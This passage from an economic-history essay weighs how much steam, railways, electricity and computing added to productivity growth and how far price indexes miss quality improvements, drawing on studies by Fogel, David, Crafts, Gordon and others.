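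Counting more engines would raise the estimate of steam's contribution, perhaps substantially by 1870. But the early figures are so small that even a large correction would add little. If engines had earned three times the estimated share of national income in 1800–1830 and horsepower had grown at the same rate, steam would still have added only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

### Did America need its railways?

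By 1890 railways carried goods across the whole United States, and historians had long considered them indispensable to its growth. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel tested this by asking how much it would have cost to move the same goods without them, using rivers, canals and wagons. He called the difference the "social saving". Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, gives the formula for a comparison with water transport:

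social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail

Suppose railways carry 10 million tonnes at $2 a tonne, and boats would charge $5. The social saving is the extra cost of sending the same goods by boat, which is $30 million. This looks like an upper limit on the loss from not having railways, because at $5 a tonne people would send fewer goods and avoid some of the extra cost. If every market is competitive, national income would also fall by at most this amount without the railways.

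Fogel's method counts only what railways added beyond the next best use of the same resources. He assumed that the money invested in railways would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Crafts's estimates for steam also include the contribution of the new equipment, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable.

Fogel concluded that the railways were not indispensable. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, report his estimate of the loss without them as 2.7% of GDP, while Bottomley reports it as 5%. Even a 5% loss, spread over the 60 years after the first American railways opened around 1830, comes to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

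In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) measured the effect of railways using land values instead of transport costs. They mapped railways and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. A county had good "market access" if it could trade cheaply with places where many people lived. Farmland became more valuable when a railway improved its county's market access. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that building more canals would have prevented only 13% of the loss.

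The 64% fall applies only to farmland. According to Hornbeck and Rotemberg, the loss in the later published version amounts to 3.2% of national product a year. The study therefore roughly agrees with Fogel on the size of the total loss, but disagrees with him about how easily canals could have replaced the railways.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg reach a much larger figure because, unlike both earlier studies, they do not assume that the economy is perfectly competitive. Under perfect competition, firms expand until the last dollar they spend on labour and materials produces only a dollar's worth of goods, so a railway that makes a factory expand creates no benefit beyond cheaper transport. But census data from 1860 to 1880 show that American manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for each dollar of revenue. They were producing too little, perhaps because they had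 market power or could not borrow enough to expand.

If a railway leads such a factory to sell another $100 of goods, the factory uses about $80 of inputs and the economy gains $20. Fogel's method leaves out this $20 because it is not a saving in transport, and land values leave it out because it does not go to landowners. The social saving is therefore not an upper limit on the gains from the railway, which grow as production expands.

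The total depends heavily on what would have happened to the population:

| Estimate | Where it looks for the gains | Annual loss without railways in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Cheaper transport | 2.7% or 5% of GDP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Higher land values | 3.2% of national product |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Expansion of other industries | 5.5% of GDP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population 66% lower | Expansion of other industries | 26.7% of GDP |

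The last two figures are in addition to the direct savings in transport. Even with the same population, the total would be 8.2% of GDP, about three times the 2.7% that Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute to Fogel.

The 26.7% figure assumes that people would have left the United States, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as workers actually were in 1890. The economy would therefore have been much smaller. As with farming, much of the gain from the technology was a larger population. If the population had stayed the same, workers' living standards would have fallen by about a third. Hornbeck and Rotemberg expect the truth to lie between the two cases. If the country had lost only its 1890 immigrants and their American-born white children, its population would have been a third smaller, the productivity loss would have been 14%, and workers' living standards would have fallen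 by 22%.

These results depend on the gap between what inputs cost and what they produce. If there were no gap, the estimated loss would be zero by construction. Hornbeck and Rotemberg have detailed cost data only for manufacturing and assume similar gaps in farming and other industries. If the gaps existed only in manufacturing, the estimated loss would fall from 26.7% to 16.5%. That is still several times Fogel's result, so the disagreement does not depend entirely on the untested assumption about other industries.

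By these estimates, railways sped up growth noticeably. Productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6% lower without the lines built after 1860, a difference of about half a percentage point of growth a year over three decades.

Under modern rules, GDP would include all the extra goods that factories made and sold. The dispute is about how much of American growth to credit to the railways, whose owners received only about 7% of the total benefit. A technology can therefore look unimportant in its own industry's figures while much of its contribution appears in other industries' output.

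### A slow start and a lasting rise

The revisions to British growth show how uncertain these histories are. The old estimate of 2.7% a year implies that the economy more than doubled between 1800 and 1830, while the newer estimate of 1.6% implies that it grew by about 60%. The estimates differ because historians changed the weights and the price index. The newer figures may also change, particularly since old price records contain little information about improvements in quality. Basing a general rule about technology and GDP on a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point would be risky.

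The broad pattern is more secure because evidence from both wages and output supports it. Productivity growth was slow in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution and then rose. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it increased from 2% per decade before 1800 to 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Crafts, following the historian Joel Mokyr, stresses that invention continued after the initial burst. Engineers kept improving the original machines, and growing scientific knowledge led to new ones.

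Even this faster growth of 5% a decade, or about 0.5% a year, was modest by modern standards. The British case supports a long delay followed by a lasting increase in growth, but growth came nowhere near 30% a year.

The delay would also have been hard to recognise at the time. In 1830, more than 60 years after Watt's patent, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Its contribution rose tenfold over the next two decades, but an economist with perfect data in 1830 could reasonably have concluded that steam would never matter much to the economy as a whole.

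## How long did electricity and computers take to show up in productivity?

Economists judging the effect of computers in the 1980s faced much the same problem as someone judging steam in 1830. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon called this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

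*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US TFP grew by about 1.4% a year between 1890 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. Over those 23 years, the output from the same labour and capital rose by less than 1%, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have raised it by 38%. Growth remained slow after Solow's remark, with labour productivity rising by 0.83% a year in 1988–96, compared with about 3.1% in 1950–72.

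The paradox combines the questions of why productivity growth fell so far and why computers did not make up for it. The fall may have had little to do with computers, since it began well before most offices had one.

Paul David, an economic historian, grouped economists' answers into three: the statistics were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were real but would take decades to arrive. David had argued for the third since 1989, mainly by comparing the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity.

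### Why one big motor changed little

Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in September 1882, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The first factory to drive its machinery with electricity probably did so the following year, but most factories took decades to follow. The figures for 1899 onwards come from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, and the earliest from David:

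| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Homes also adopted electricity slowly. The share with electric light rose from 3% in 1900 to 79% in 1940, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work.

Before electricity, a factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

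The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers called this "group drive". It let a factory switch off one department while another kept working, and typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%.

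Even so, the direct savings were small because energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the total cost of making a product, according to Devine. At 3%, a 25% saving on energy lowers the total cost by only 0.75%.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying materials. With no shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, and there was room for better lighting and skylights. Belts no longer slipped and slowed the machines, or threw greasy dust into the air. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. Factories could spread over a single storey, with lighter walls and roofs, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting.

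In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarizing manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers with good results probably had more reason to report them. But even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than a factory could save on coal.

Although engineers knew this in 1901, most factories waited until the 1920s, partly because unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle the heaviest load its machine might face. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914–17 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

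The main obstacle was that the old factories still worked. An owner planning a new factory could compare the full cost of both designs, but an owner with a working steam-powered factory had already paid for it, so a new one had to be enough of an improvement to justify scrapping the old. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

### The surge of the 1920s

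TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

This breadth suggests a common cause. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished between growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and growth like mushrooms, which pop up in scattered places. David and Wright classed the growth of the 1920s as yeast-like. They also found that the capital factories needed per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, after rising in most of them for decades. We would expect this if owners were removing shafts, building lighter factories and moving materials through them faster.

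Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe brought more than a million people a year to the United States before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended it. After 1920, industrial wages relative to general prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers, just as unit drive was making jobs easier to reorganise.

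Comparisons between industries suggest that electricity played a large but partial role in productivity growth. David and Wright estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth in the 1920s, a little under half of the total. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) reports that in an earlier, simpler test by David across 15 industries, the spread of motors accounted for about a quarter of the differences in how much productivity growth sped up. Swedish productivity growth also rose in the 1920s, but the industries that added motors fastest were not the ones where productivity grew most.

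Manufacturing made up about 30% of US GDP, so 2.4 points of extra growth there added about 0.7 points to growth in the whole economy.

### Did economists expect too much of computers?

David argued that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the twentieth century. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. If the comparison holds, Solow was looking for the computer's effect at a stage when electricity had barely affected productivity either.

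A new technology can spread fast at first without adding much to productivity growth. An increase from 1% to 2% of factories doubles the number of users but changes only one factory in a hundred, while an increase from 50% to 60% raises the number of users by only a fifth but changes ten in a hundred. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it passes 50% adoption. Factory electrification in the United States reached that point around 1919.

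He also saw a parallel in the many companies that bought personal computers but kept their central mainframes, using the personal computers as little more than screens for the mainframe. They were paying for two systems without reorganising the work, much as factories with group drive had paid for motors while keeping their shafts.

But David did not think the parallel guaranteed that computers would bring a surge in productivity. He thought the timing would depend on what companies and governments did, and that some close matches in the figures could be coincidence. Critics objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices. David replied that the main constraint in both cases was the time it took to change everything around the new machine, not price.

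Another answer is that computers were already adding a good deal to growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares them with steam and electricity, using much the same method as Crafts's later estimates for steam. In 1974–90, for example, the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 28.8% a year but earned only 1% of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. Crafts also counted productivity gains in making the equipment and, for electricity, the gains from redesigned factories.

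| Technology | Period | Points added to annual growth | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam (Britain) | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity (US) | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing and communications (US) | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing and communications (US) | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
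| Computing and communications (US) | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Even before 1995, computing added far more to growth than steam had in its early decades, and at least as much as electricity had in its own. Crafts concluded that the true puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon, since any new kind of equipment makes up a very small share of the economy at first.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards computing, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody did the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution. Without it, computing would have contributed about 0.5 points in 1974–90, still far above steam's contribution and close to electricity's 0.56.

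Computers compare less well with electricity on productivity gains among their users. Most of electricity's contribution in the 1920s came from redesigned factories, and without them it would have been only about 0.3 points. Crafts had no equivalent estimate for computers, because economists had found little sign before the late 1990s that computers raised TFP in the industries that used them. He accepted that this lack of evidence was the paradox, if there was one.

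His answer also doesn't explain why TFP growth had collapsed, which is the first part of Solow's puzzle. The small weight of computers in the economy explains only why they could not offset a large slowdown. David made this point about a similar argument by the economist Daniel Sichel.

### The revival and the industries behind it

US productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s. Adjusted for the business cycle, labour productivity grew 1.7 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2001 than in 1973–95, and TFP growth tripled. The recovery seemed to support David, who had predicted such gains.

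Edquist and Henrekson calculate that productivity growth rose noticeably 40 to 50 years after the first power stations, and after a similar interval following the invention of the transistor in 1947. For steam, they put the delay at about 140 years. These figures depend heavily on the starting point. The delay for steam falls to about 90 years if counted from James Watt's engine instead of Thomas Newcomen's earlier one, and the delay for computing falls to about 25 years if counted from the microprocessor of the early 1970s instead of the transistor. This history supports expecting a delay of decades, but not a more precise forecast.

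Edquist and Henrekson also separated industries that make a new technology from those that use it, and found that the two American surges differed. In the 1920s, TFP grew by 5.1% a year in manufacturing but by only 3.5% in the industry that made electrical machinery, so most of the gains were in factories that used motors. In 1996–2000, output per worker grew by 31.1% a year in the industry that made computers and office machines and by 20.8% in the one that made radio, television and communication equipment, compared with an average of 4.5% across manufacturing. This concentration of growth in a few industries fits Harberger's mushrooms better than his yeast.

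Part of the contrast may come from how statisticians measured prices. In Sweden the price of electric motors fell by about 70% between 1919 and 1929, while consumer prices fell by 37%. After adjusting motor prices for quality, Edquist found that labour productivity in the Swedish electrical machinery industry grew by 12.1% a year in the 1920s. American makers of electrical machinery may have improved much faster than the official figures indicate.

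Still, fast progress in making computers was not enough to raise growth in the whole economy. In all five European countries that Edquist and Henrekson studied, the manufacturing industry with the fastest productivity growth in the late 1990s made information or communication equipment. None of the five had an economy-wide acceleration like that of the United States. By one estimate, US productivity growth was 1.1 percentage points higher than Europe's in the late 1990s, and 0.9 points of this gap came from retailing, wholesale trade and finance, which used computers heavily but did not make them.

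The revival lasted about a decade. Syverson (2022) reported in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to an Australian workshop, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 and by 1.2% in 2005–21. This is a problem for the comparison with electricity, because David and Wright regard the surge of the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. If the gains from computers had only been delayed, one would expect them to have lasted longer.

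### Investment that the accounts miss

Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. When a company buys a computer, the accounts record an investment. If it then spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its procedures, the accounts record the wages but usually no new asset, although the company has built something that will be useful for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that a general-purpose technology needs a great deal of this unrecorded investment, which makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later.

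Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who each make $100,000 of goods a year. A new technology arrives, and five of them stop making goods for two years to reorganise the work of the rest. This uses $1 million of labour in total. Afterwards the five return to production, and the better organisation raises the economy's output by $200,000 a year.

| | Before | Two years of reorganisation | Afterwards |
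|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | $10.0 million | $9.5 million | $10.2 million |
| Unrecorded investment per year | none | $0.5 million | none |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $95,000 | $102,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5% and later jumps by 7.4%, so its graph looks like a letter J. Both changes are misleading. During the reorganisation the workers still produced $10 million a year, but $500,000 of that was an asset that statisticians didn't count. The extra $200,000 afterwards was a 20% return on that asset. If statisticians counted the asset as an input, as they do with machinery, they would find no TFP growth. TFP would rise only if the new technology also produced gains beyond the return on this investment.

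The dip in measured productivity appears while firms are investing faster in unrecorded assets than in recorded ones, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* Once this investment slows and its benefits appear in ordinary output, official figures start to overstate productivity growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock-market prices to estimate the size of the effect. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of its training, procedures and other unrecorded investments. Share prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' optimism, so the measure is indirect. After adjusting for investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

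The gap was therefore still widening 13 years after the revival ended, and official figures were understating growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year. Computing as a whole had not yet reached the later part of the J, in which official figures overstate growth. An error of this size matters when TFP is growing by 1% a year or less, but it is too small to make explosive growth look ordinary.

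The J-curve combines two of the four explanations of low measured growth, a real delay and a measurement error. The factories in David's history were late to gain from electricity because their owners had not yet rebuilt them, and perfect statistics would have shown the same delay. The J-curve adds a measurement error because the accounts don't count the work of reorganising as output.

### Why did growth stay near 2%?

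US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones points out. That made income per person almost 20 times as high. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during this period, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate.

Delay alone cannot explain this, because delayed gains should raise growth when they come. Growth did rise in the 1920s and the late 1990s, but the effect on the long-run average was small. According to David's figures, TFP in the whole US economy grew only slightly faster in 1929–66 than in 1890–1929, even after factories had electrified.

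One interpretation is that each technology contributed little to overall growth, because growth comes from thousands of improvements and even a famous invention accounts for only a few of them. Without electric motors, engineers would have worked harder on steam and petrol engines, and investors would have funded those instead. Robert Fogel likewise argued that no single innovation was vital to American growth in the nineteenth century.

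The other interpretation is that each technology kept growth from falling. Suppose steam adds 0.5 points to annual growth of 2%, and its contribution then fades to 0.1 as engineers run out of ways to improve it. If electricity's contribution meanwhile rises from zero to 0.4, growth stays at 2%. Growth would have fallen to 1.6% without electricity, but because the rate stayed constant, electricity's effect isn't visible in it.

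Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in 1899–1929, when GDP per person was growing by about 2% a year. If nothing had taken its place, growth would have been about 1.4%, and Americans would have been roughly 15% poorer by 1929. But Crafts's method, unlike Fogel's, does not subtract what the next best investment would have added. Which of the two interpretations is right depends largely on what people would have invented and built instead, which growth statistics do not measure.

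The steady trend in GDP per person is also a poor guide to technology, because the sources of growth have changed. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) attributes at least three-quarters of the growth in US labour productivity between 1890 and 1966 to TFP, but much less before and after. GDP per person grew by about 2.3% a year in 1974–90, during the productivity slowdown that puzzled Solow. TFP was almost flat, so this growth must have come mainly from more capital, more work per person and better-educated workers.

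This gives some support to the second interpretation, since it shows that one source of growth can take over as another weakens. If the same is true of AI, it could bring large benefits and still leave growth at 2%, because growth would otherwise have fallen. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, even though other technologies did not do so over 150 years.

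## How much quality improvement do price statistics miss?

Measured growth may also have stayed near 2% because price statistics missed much of the improvement from electricity, cars and computers. If statisticians miss a one-percentage-point improvement in quality, they overstate inflation by one point and understate real growth by about the same amount.

Average prices are a poor guide to inflation because what people buy can change. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show that the average price of a notebook computer has risen because buyers have shifted to better models. A price index has to separate inflation from such shifts, and each of the usual methods for doing so can fail.

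### How an index handles a new model

The simplest method, a matched-model index, compares only products that shops sold in identical form in both periods. This avoids comparing products of different quality, but it misses any price change that happens when a new model replaces an old one. Robert Gordon, in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, describes errors in both directions. The index understates the fall in computer prices because makers tend to cut prices when they bring out new models, and it understates the rise in clothing prices because shops tend to raise prices when styles change. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the official matched-model index also understated the fall in microprocessor prices once the posted prices of existing chips stopped moving much.

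When a product disappears, statisticians can link its replacement into the index. This method treats the whole price difference between the two as a difference in quality. Suppose a shop sells a dress for $40 in spring and sells the last few for $20 in autumn. The next spring it sells a new style of the same quality for $42. An index that follows the old dress down to $20 and then links in the new one shows that prices have halved, when they have risen by 5%. After three such years, the index would be an eighth of its starting level. Gordon warns that clothing indexes are prone to large errors of this kind unless statisticians take extreme care.

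Hedonic adjustment estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives the example of vacuum cleaners. If 10% more suction usually costs an extra $10, and the price of vacuum cleaners rises by $10 while their suction improves by 10%, there has been no inflation.

A hedonic index can compare models that were never sold at the same time, but it captures only the features statisticians record. Without data on noise and durability, for example, it misses that a new vacuum cleaner is quieter or breaks sooner. Even a well-built hedonic index gives only an upper limit on the change in the cost of living, as *The Price of Intelligence* notes, citing a 2003 result by the economist Ariel Pakes. An index for AI services would also need a capability scale on which the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful, not just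 their order.

Entirely new products have no earlier model to match. Agencies have often waited years before including them, and by then much of the fall in their prices had already happened. Sears, the American mail-order company, first listed room air conditioners in its catalogue in 1952, but they did not enter the US consumer price index (CPI) until 1964.

Even a statistics agency that added a product to its price index on the product's first day of sale would miss the gain from being able to buy it at all. Economists can estimate this gain by working out the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product and treating its arrival as a fall from that price. If mobile phone service costs $60 a month and the last customer would drop it at $200, its arrival counts as a 70% price cut. Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, applied this approach to mobile phones, which went on sale in the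 United States in 1983 but did not enter the CPI until 1998. The method's weakness is that it relies on estimates of demand at prices no company ever charged.

### Pricing light instead of lamps

The economist William Nordhaus priced the light that lamps gave instead of comparing the lamps themselves. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, in the mid-1990s he burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil.

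With measurements like these and the price of fuel, one can calculate the price of a given amount of light. Suppose an evening of candlelight costs $1, and a new lamp costs $2 an evening but gives 20 times as much light. The price of light has fallen by 90%. An index that links the lamp to the candle shows no change, because it counts the extra dollar as payment for quality and leaves out the rest of the improvement. If the same thing happens with gas, then electric bulbs, and then better bulbs, the errors multiply.

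Lighting suits this method unusually well because people have wanted much the same thing from it for thousands of years. It is harder to say what a unit of clothing or medicine is. But Nordhaus also asked how much living standards would have grown if price indexes in general overstated inflation. Gordon reports the results for real wages between 1800 and 1992:

| Assumed overstatement of inflation | Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 |
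|---|---|
| None (official data) | 13 to 18 times |
| 0.5 points a year | 40 times |
| 1.4 points a year | 190 times |

Charles Hulten, the conference discussant for Nordhaus's paper, pointed out that the real wage growth in the last row implies that people in 1800 were impossibly poor. Gordon calculates that, at the higher rate, the median American household in 1800 would have lived on $143 a year in 1992 prices, or 39 cents a day. That would have bought 1.3 pounds of potatoes for the whole household, with nothing left for clothes or shelter.

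Projecting the same error back to 1569, the last year of the painter Pieter Bruegel's life, gives a household income of $5.59 a year, even if official figures would have shown no wage growth between 1569 and 1800. That income would have bought less than an ounce of potatoes a day. But the people in Bruegel's paintings often look well fed and well dressed, with solid houses behind them.

Gordon concludes that official indexes must at some time have understated inflation for several major kinds of spending. Poor households in 1800 spent much of their income on food, and a potato has improved far less than a lamp. An error estimated from the products that changed most cannot be projected back onto the whole budget of people who hardly bought them. The paradox therefore rules out a large, constant overstatement of inflation across all spending for centuries, but not a large error for particular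 goods or for a few decades.

### Five million Sears listings

Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT looked for such an error in the twentieth century. Their 2026 paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution presents in *Cataloging Growth*, uses 5.1 million product listings from Sears catalogues between 1900 and 1990. For much of this period, no price index adjusts systematically for quality.

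They first used large language models to extract information about each product. They then turned the text into embeddings, long lists of numbers in which similar descriptions get similar values, and estimated how prices depended on these numbers. This is hedonic adjustment using thousands of words instead of a short list of features. With estimates of what a given description was worth in a given year, the two economists could compare products that Sears never sold at the same time. They used these comparisons to infer how much the cost of living changed each year.

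Americans' real consumption of goods grew by a factor of 10.3 between 1900 and 1990 (about 2.6% a year) when measured with standard deflators, and by a factor of 39 (about 4.2% a year) when measured with the new index. Both figures start from the same spending, so the difference of about 1.5 percentage points a year comes from the new index's lower estimate of inflation.

Price records can miss an improvement when a product gets better but its price stays the same. City Journal reports, for example, that $5.98 bought a durable plaid gingham dress in 1922, a more intricate silk and wool one with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an all-silk one with an even more ornate cut in 1928.

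The results cover only goods, so they do not show whether statisticians also missed improvements in housing, medical care or haircuts. If goods had made up half of consumer spending throughout, and the figures for everything else were right, total consumption would have grown about 0.75 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show. That would be a large revision, but not enough to imply explosive growth.

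The new index differs most from the standard ones before the Second World War. Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink find that goods consumption grew faster before 1945 than after it, the reverse of the conventional view. If they are right, consumers gained more while electricity and cars were spreading than the old figures suggest, and it is harder to resolve the Bruegel paradox by assuming that price indexes missed quality only in recent decades.

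Sears prices may not have tracked prices at other shops. Gordon, who used the same catalogues earlier, thinks mail-order companies were more efficient than ordinary retailers early in the century and less efficient later. In appliances, Sears also moved from the cheap end of the market towards the middle. Both changes would make Sears prices rise faster than prices elsewhere, so correcting for them would probably widen the gap the new study found. An index built from descriptions could also count better advertising as better products, for example if copywriters began to praise the same dress in language they had once kept for expensive ones.

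### Did clothes get better?

Gordon reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clothing. In the CPI, clothing prices rose by a factor of 7.6 between 1914 and 1993. In the catalogues, the price of the median dress rose by a factor of 32.7, and that of the two cheapest dresses by a factor of 59.5. The CPI and the median dress price could both be right only if the quality of dresses had risen about fourfold. Gordon looked at the pictures and descriptions and thought that, if anything, the older dresses were better, with finer fabrics and more decoration.

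He then built a hedonic index from about 6,500 observations of women's dresses. It rose much faster than either the CPI for dresses or a matched-model index from the same catalogues, and stayed fairly close to the raw prices. He found that quality had hardly changed over the whole period. The official index had missed price increases that came with new styles.

The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to. Dresses could have improved in the 1920s and lost the gains later. Sears also sold many things besides dresses, and Gordon accepts that official indexes overstated inflation for many durable goods. But he extended his finding for dresses to all clothing, for which he had too few observations to build hedonic indexes, so the extension is less secure than the finding itself.

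Recent data on clothes and food mostly suggest that official statistics overstate inflation. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) used descriptions and pictures of clothes on Amazon to adjust prices for quality, and found that the adjusted prices fell between 2013 and 2017. Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices*, adjusted supermarket food prices for quality. This lowered cumulative food inflation for 2007 through 2015 from 5.9% to 2.8%, or by less than 0.4 percentage points a year. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, accounted for both quality and shoppers switching between products, and also found lower inflation than official methods do.

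### Rents, and products in the wrong category

Housing gives some of the clearest evidence that official inflation was too low. In the BLS series, American rents rose by 2.6% a year between 1914 and 2006 while overall prices rose by 3.3%, so rents would have fallen relative to other prices for most of a century. Lyons, Shertzer and Gray (2026), in *Rental Prices and the Cost of Living in the United States, 1914–2006*, trace this result to changes in how the CPI treated housing. In their consistent series, rents rose by a factor of 28.4 instead of 10.7, and the relative decline disappears.

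They also recalculated the weight of housing in the CPI. Together the changes raise average inflation from 3.3% to 3.6% a year. Over 92 years, this makes the rise in prices about 30% larger, so inflation-adjusted income would end the period nearly a quarter lower than the official CPI implies. Gordon and a co-author had already found that the CPI understated rent increases. GDP has its own deflator, but housing affects it too, partly because GDP includes an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

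*Inferring Prices from Quantities* (Argente, Hsieh and Lee, 2026) estimates that a close approximation to the BEA's price index for consumer spending understated inflation by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year between 1959 and 2019. The paper infers prices from what people buy instead of measuring quality.

Their example is yogurt. Between 2007 and 2017, makers of Greek yogurt improved its texture, added protein and cut sugar. The price per ounce gave no sign of this, but regular yogurt lost almost half of the market. If the price of regular yogurt is known, the loss of market share shows how much better value yogurt as a whole has become:

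change in log share of regular yogurt = −(σ − 1) × change in log (p ÷ P)

Here p is the price of regular yogurt, P is the quality-adjusted price of all yogurt, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one product can replace another. Suppose p stays the same and regular yogurt's share falls from 100% to 50%. If σ is 3, P has fallen by about 29%. If σ is 6.4, close to the average the paper estimates for individual supermarket products, P has fallen by only 12%. The fall is smaller because, when people switch products more easily, a smaller improvement can shift the same share of the market.

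To apply this to the whole economy, Argente and colleagues needed products whose prices they could trust. They looked for categories whose share of spending fell by about as much as the formula predicts when their relative price rose. Of BEA's 212 categories, 11 qualified, including lotteries, motorcycles, package tours, tax preparation and small electric appliances. They then used the prices and spending shares of these 11 to estimate inflation across the economy.

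Official inflation can be too low even if statisticians miss some quality improvements, because they may also give product categories the wrong weights. For example, they could classify an iPad as a computer, a television or a phone. Suppose computers make up 10% of spending and become 20% cheaper, while everything else becomes 4% more expensive. True inflation is then 1.6%. If statisticians mistakenly count other new products as computers, so that the category appears to make up 15% of spending, they will report 0.4%. Correcting only for quality can make the weighting error worse. If a hedonic adjustment increases the recorded fall in computer prices to 30%, that error grows from 1.2 percentage points to 1.7.

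Argente and colleagues find that the overall error was close to zero before BLS introduced hedonic adjustments. After 1996, spending on the 28 categories with quality adjustment grew much more slowly than their recorded prices would predict. They think this is because the figures leave out spending on new products in these categories. But if a category with falling prices gets too little weight, official inflation should be too high, so this explanation fits poorly with their main result. The hedonic adjustments may instead have exaggerated the fall in prices, or people may have had little use for more of these goods even at lower prices.

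The method also makes the strong assumption that σ is 2.91 for all categories, so a category should lose spending share whenever its relative price rises. In 68% of the categories, the estimated relationship went the other way. The paper treats this as evidence of data errors. It could equally mean that many things, such as medical care, are hard to replace, or that people spend a larger share of their income on them as they get richer. Either would shift spending shares without any measurement error.

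The estimate depends on which categories are chosen. The strictest rule for choosing them gives an error of 1.08 points a year, and looser rules give 0.34 and 0.31. A separate test, using 13,045 products selected from supermarket purchases, found an error of 0.75 points in a conventional index and similar results for various subsets. The finding is therefore less likely to be an accident of 11 unusual categories, but the test relies on the same theory of demand.

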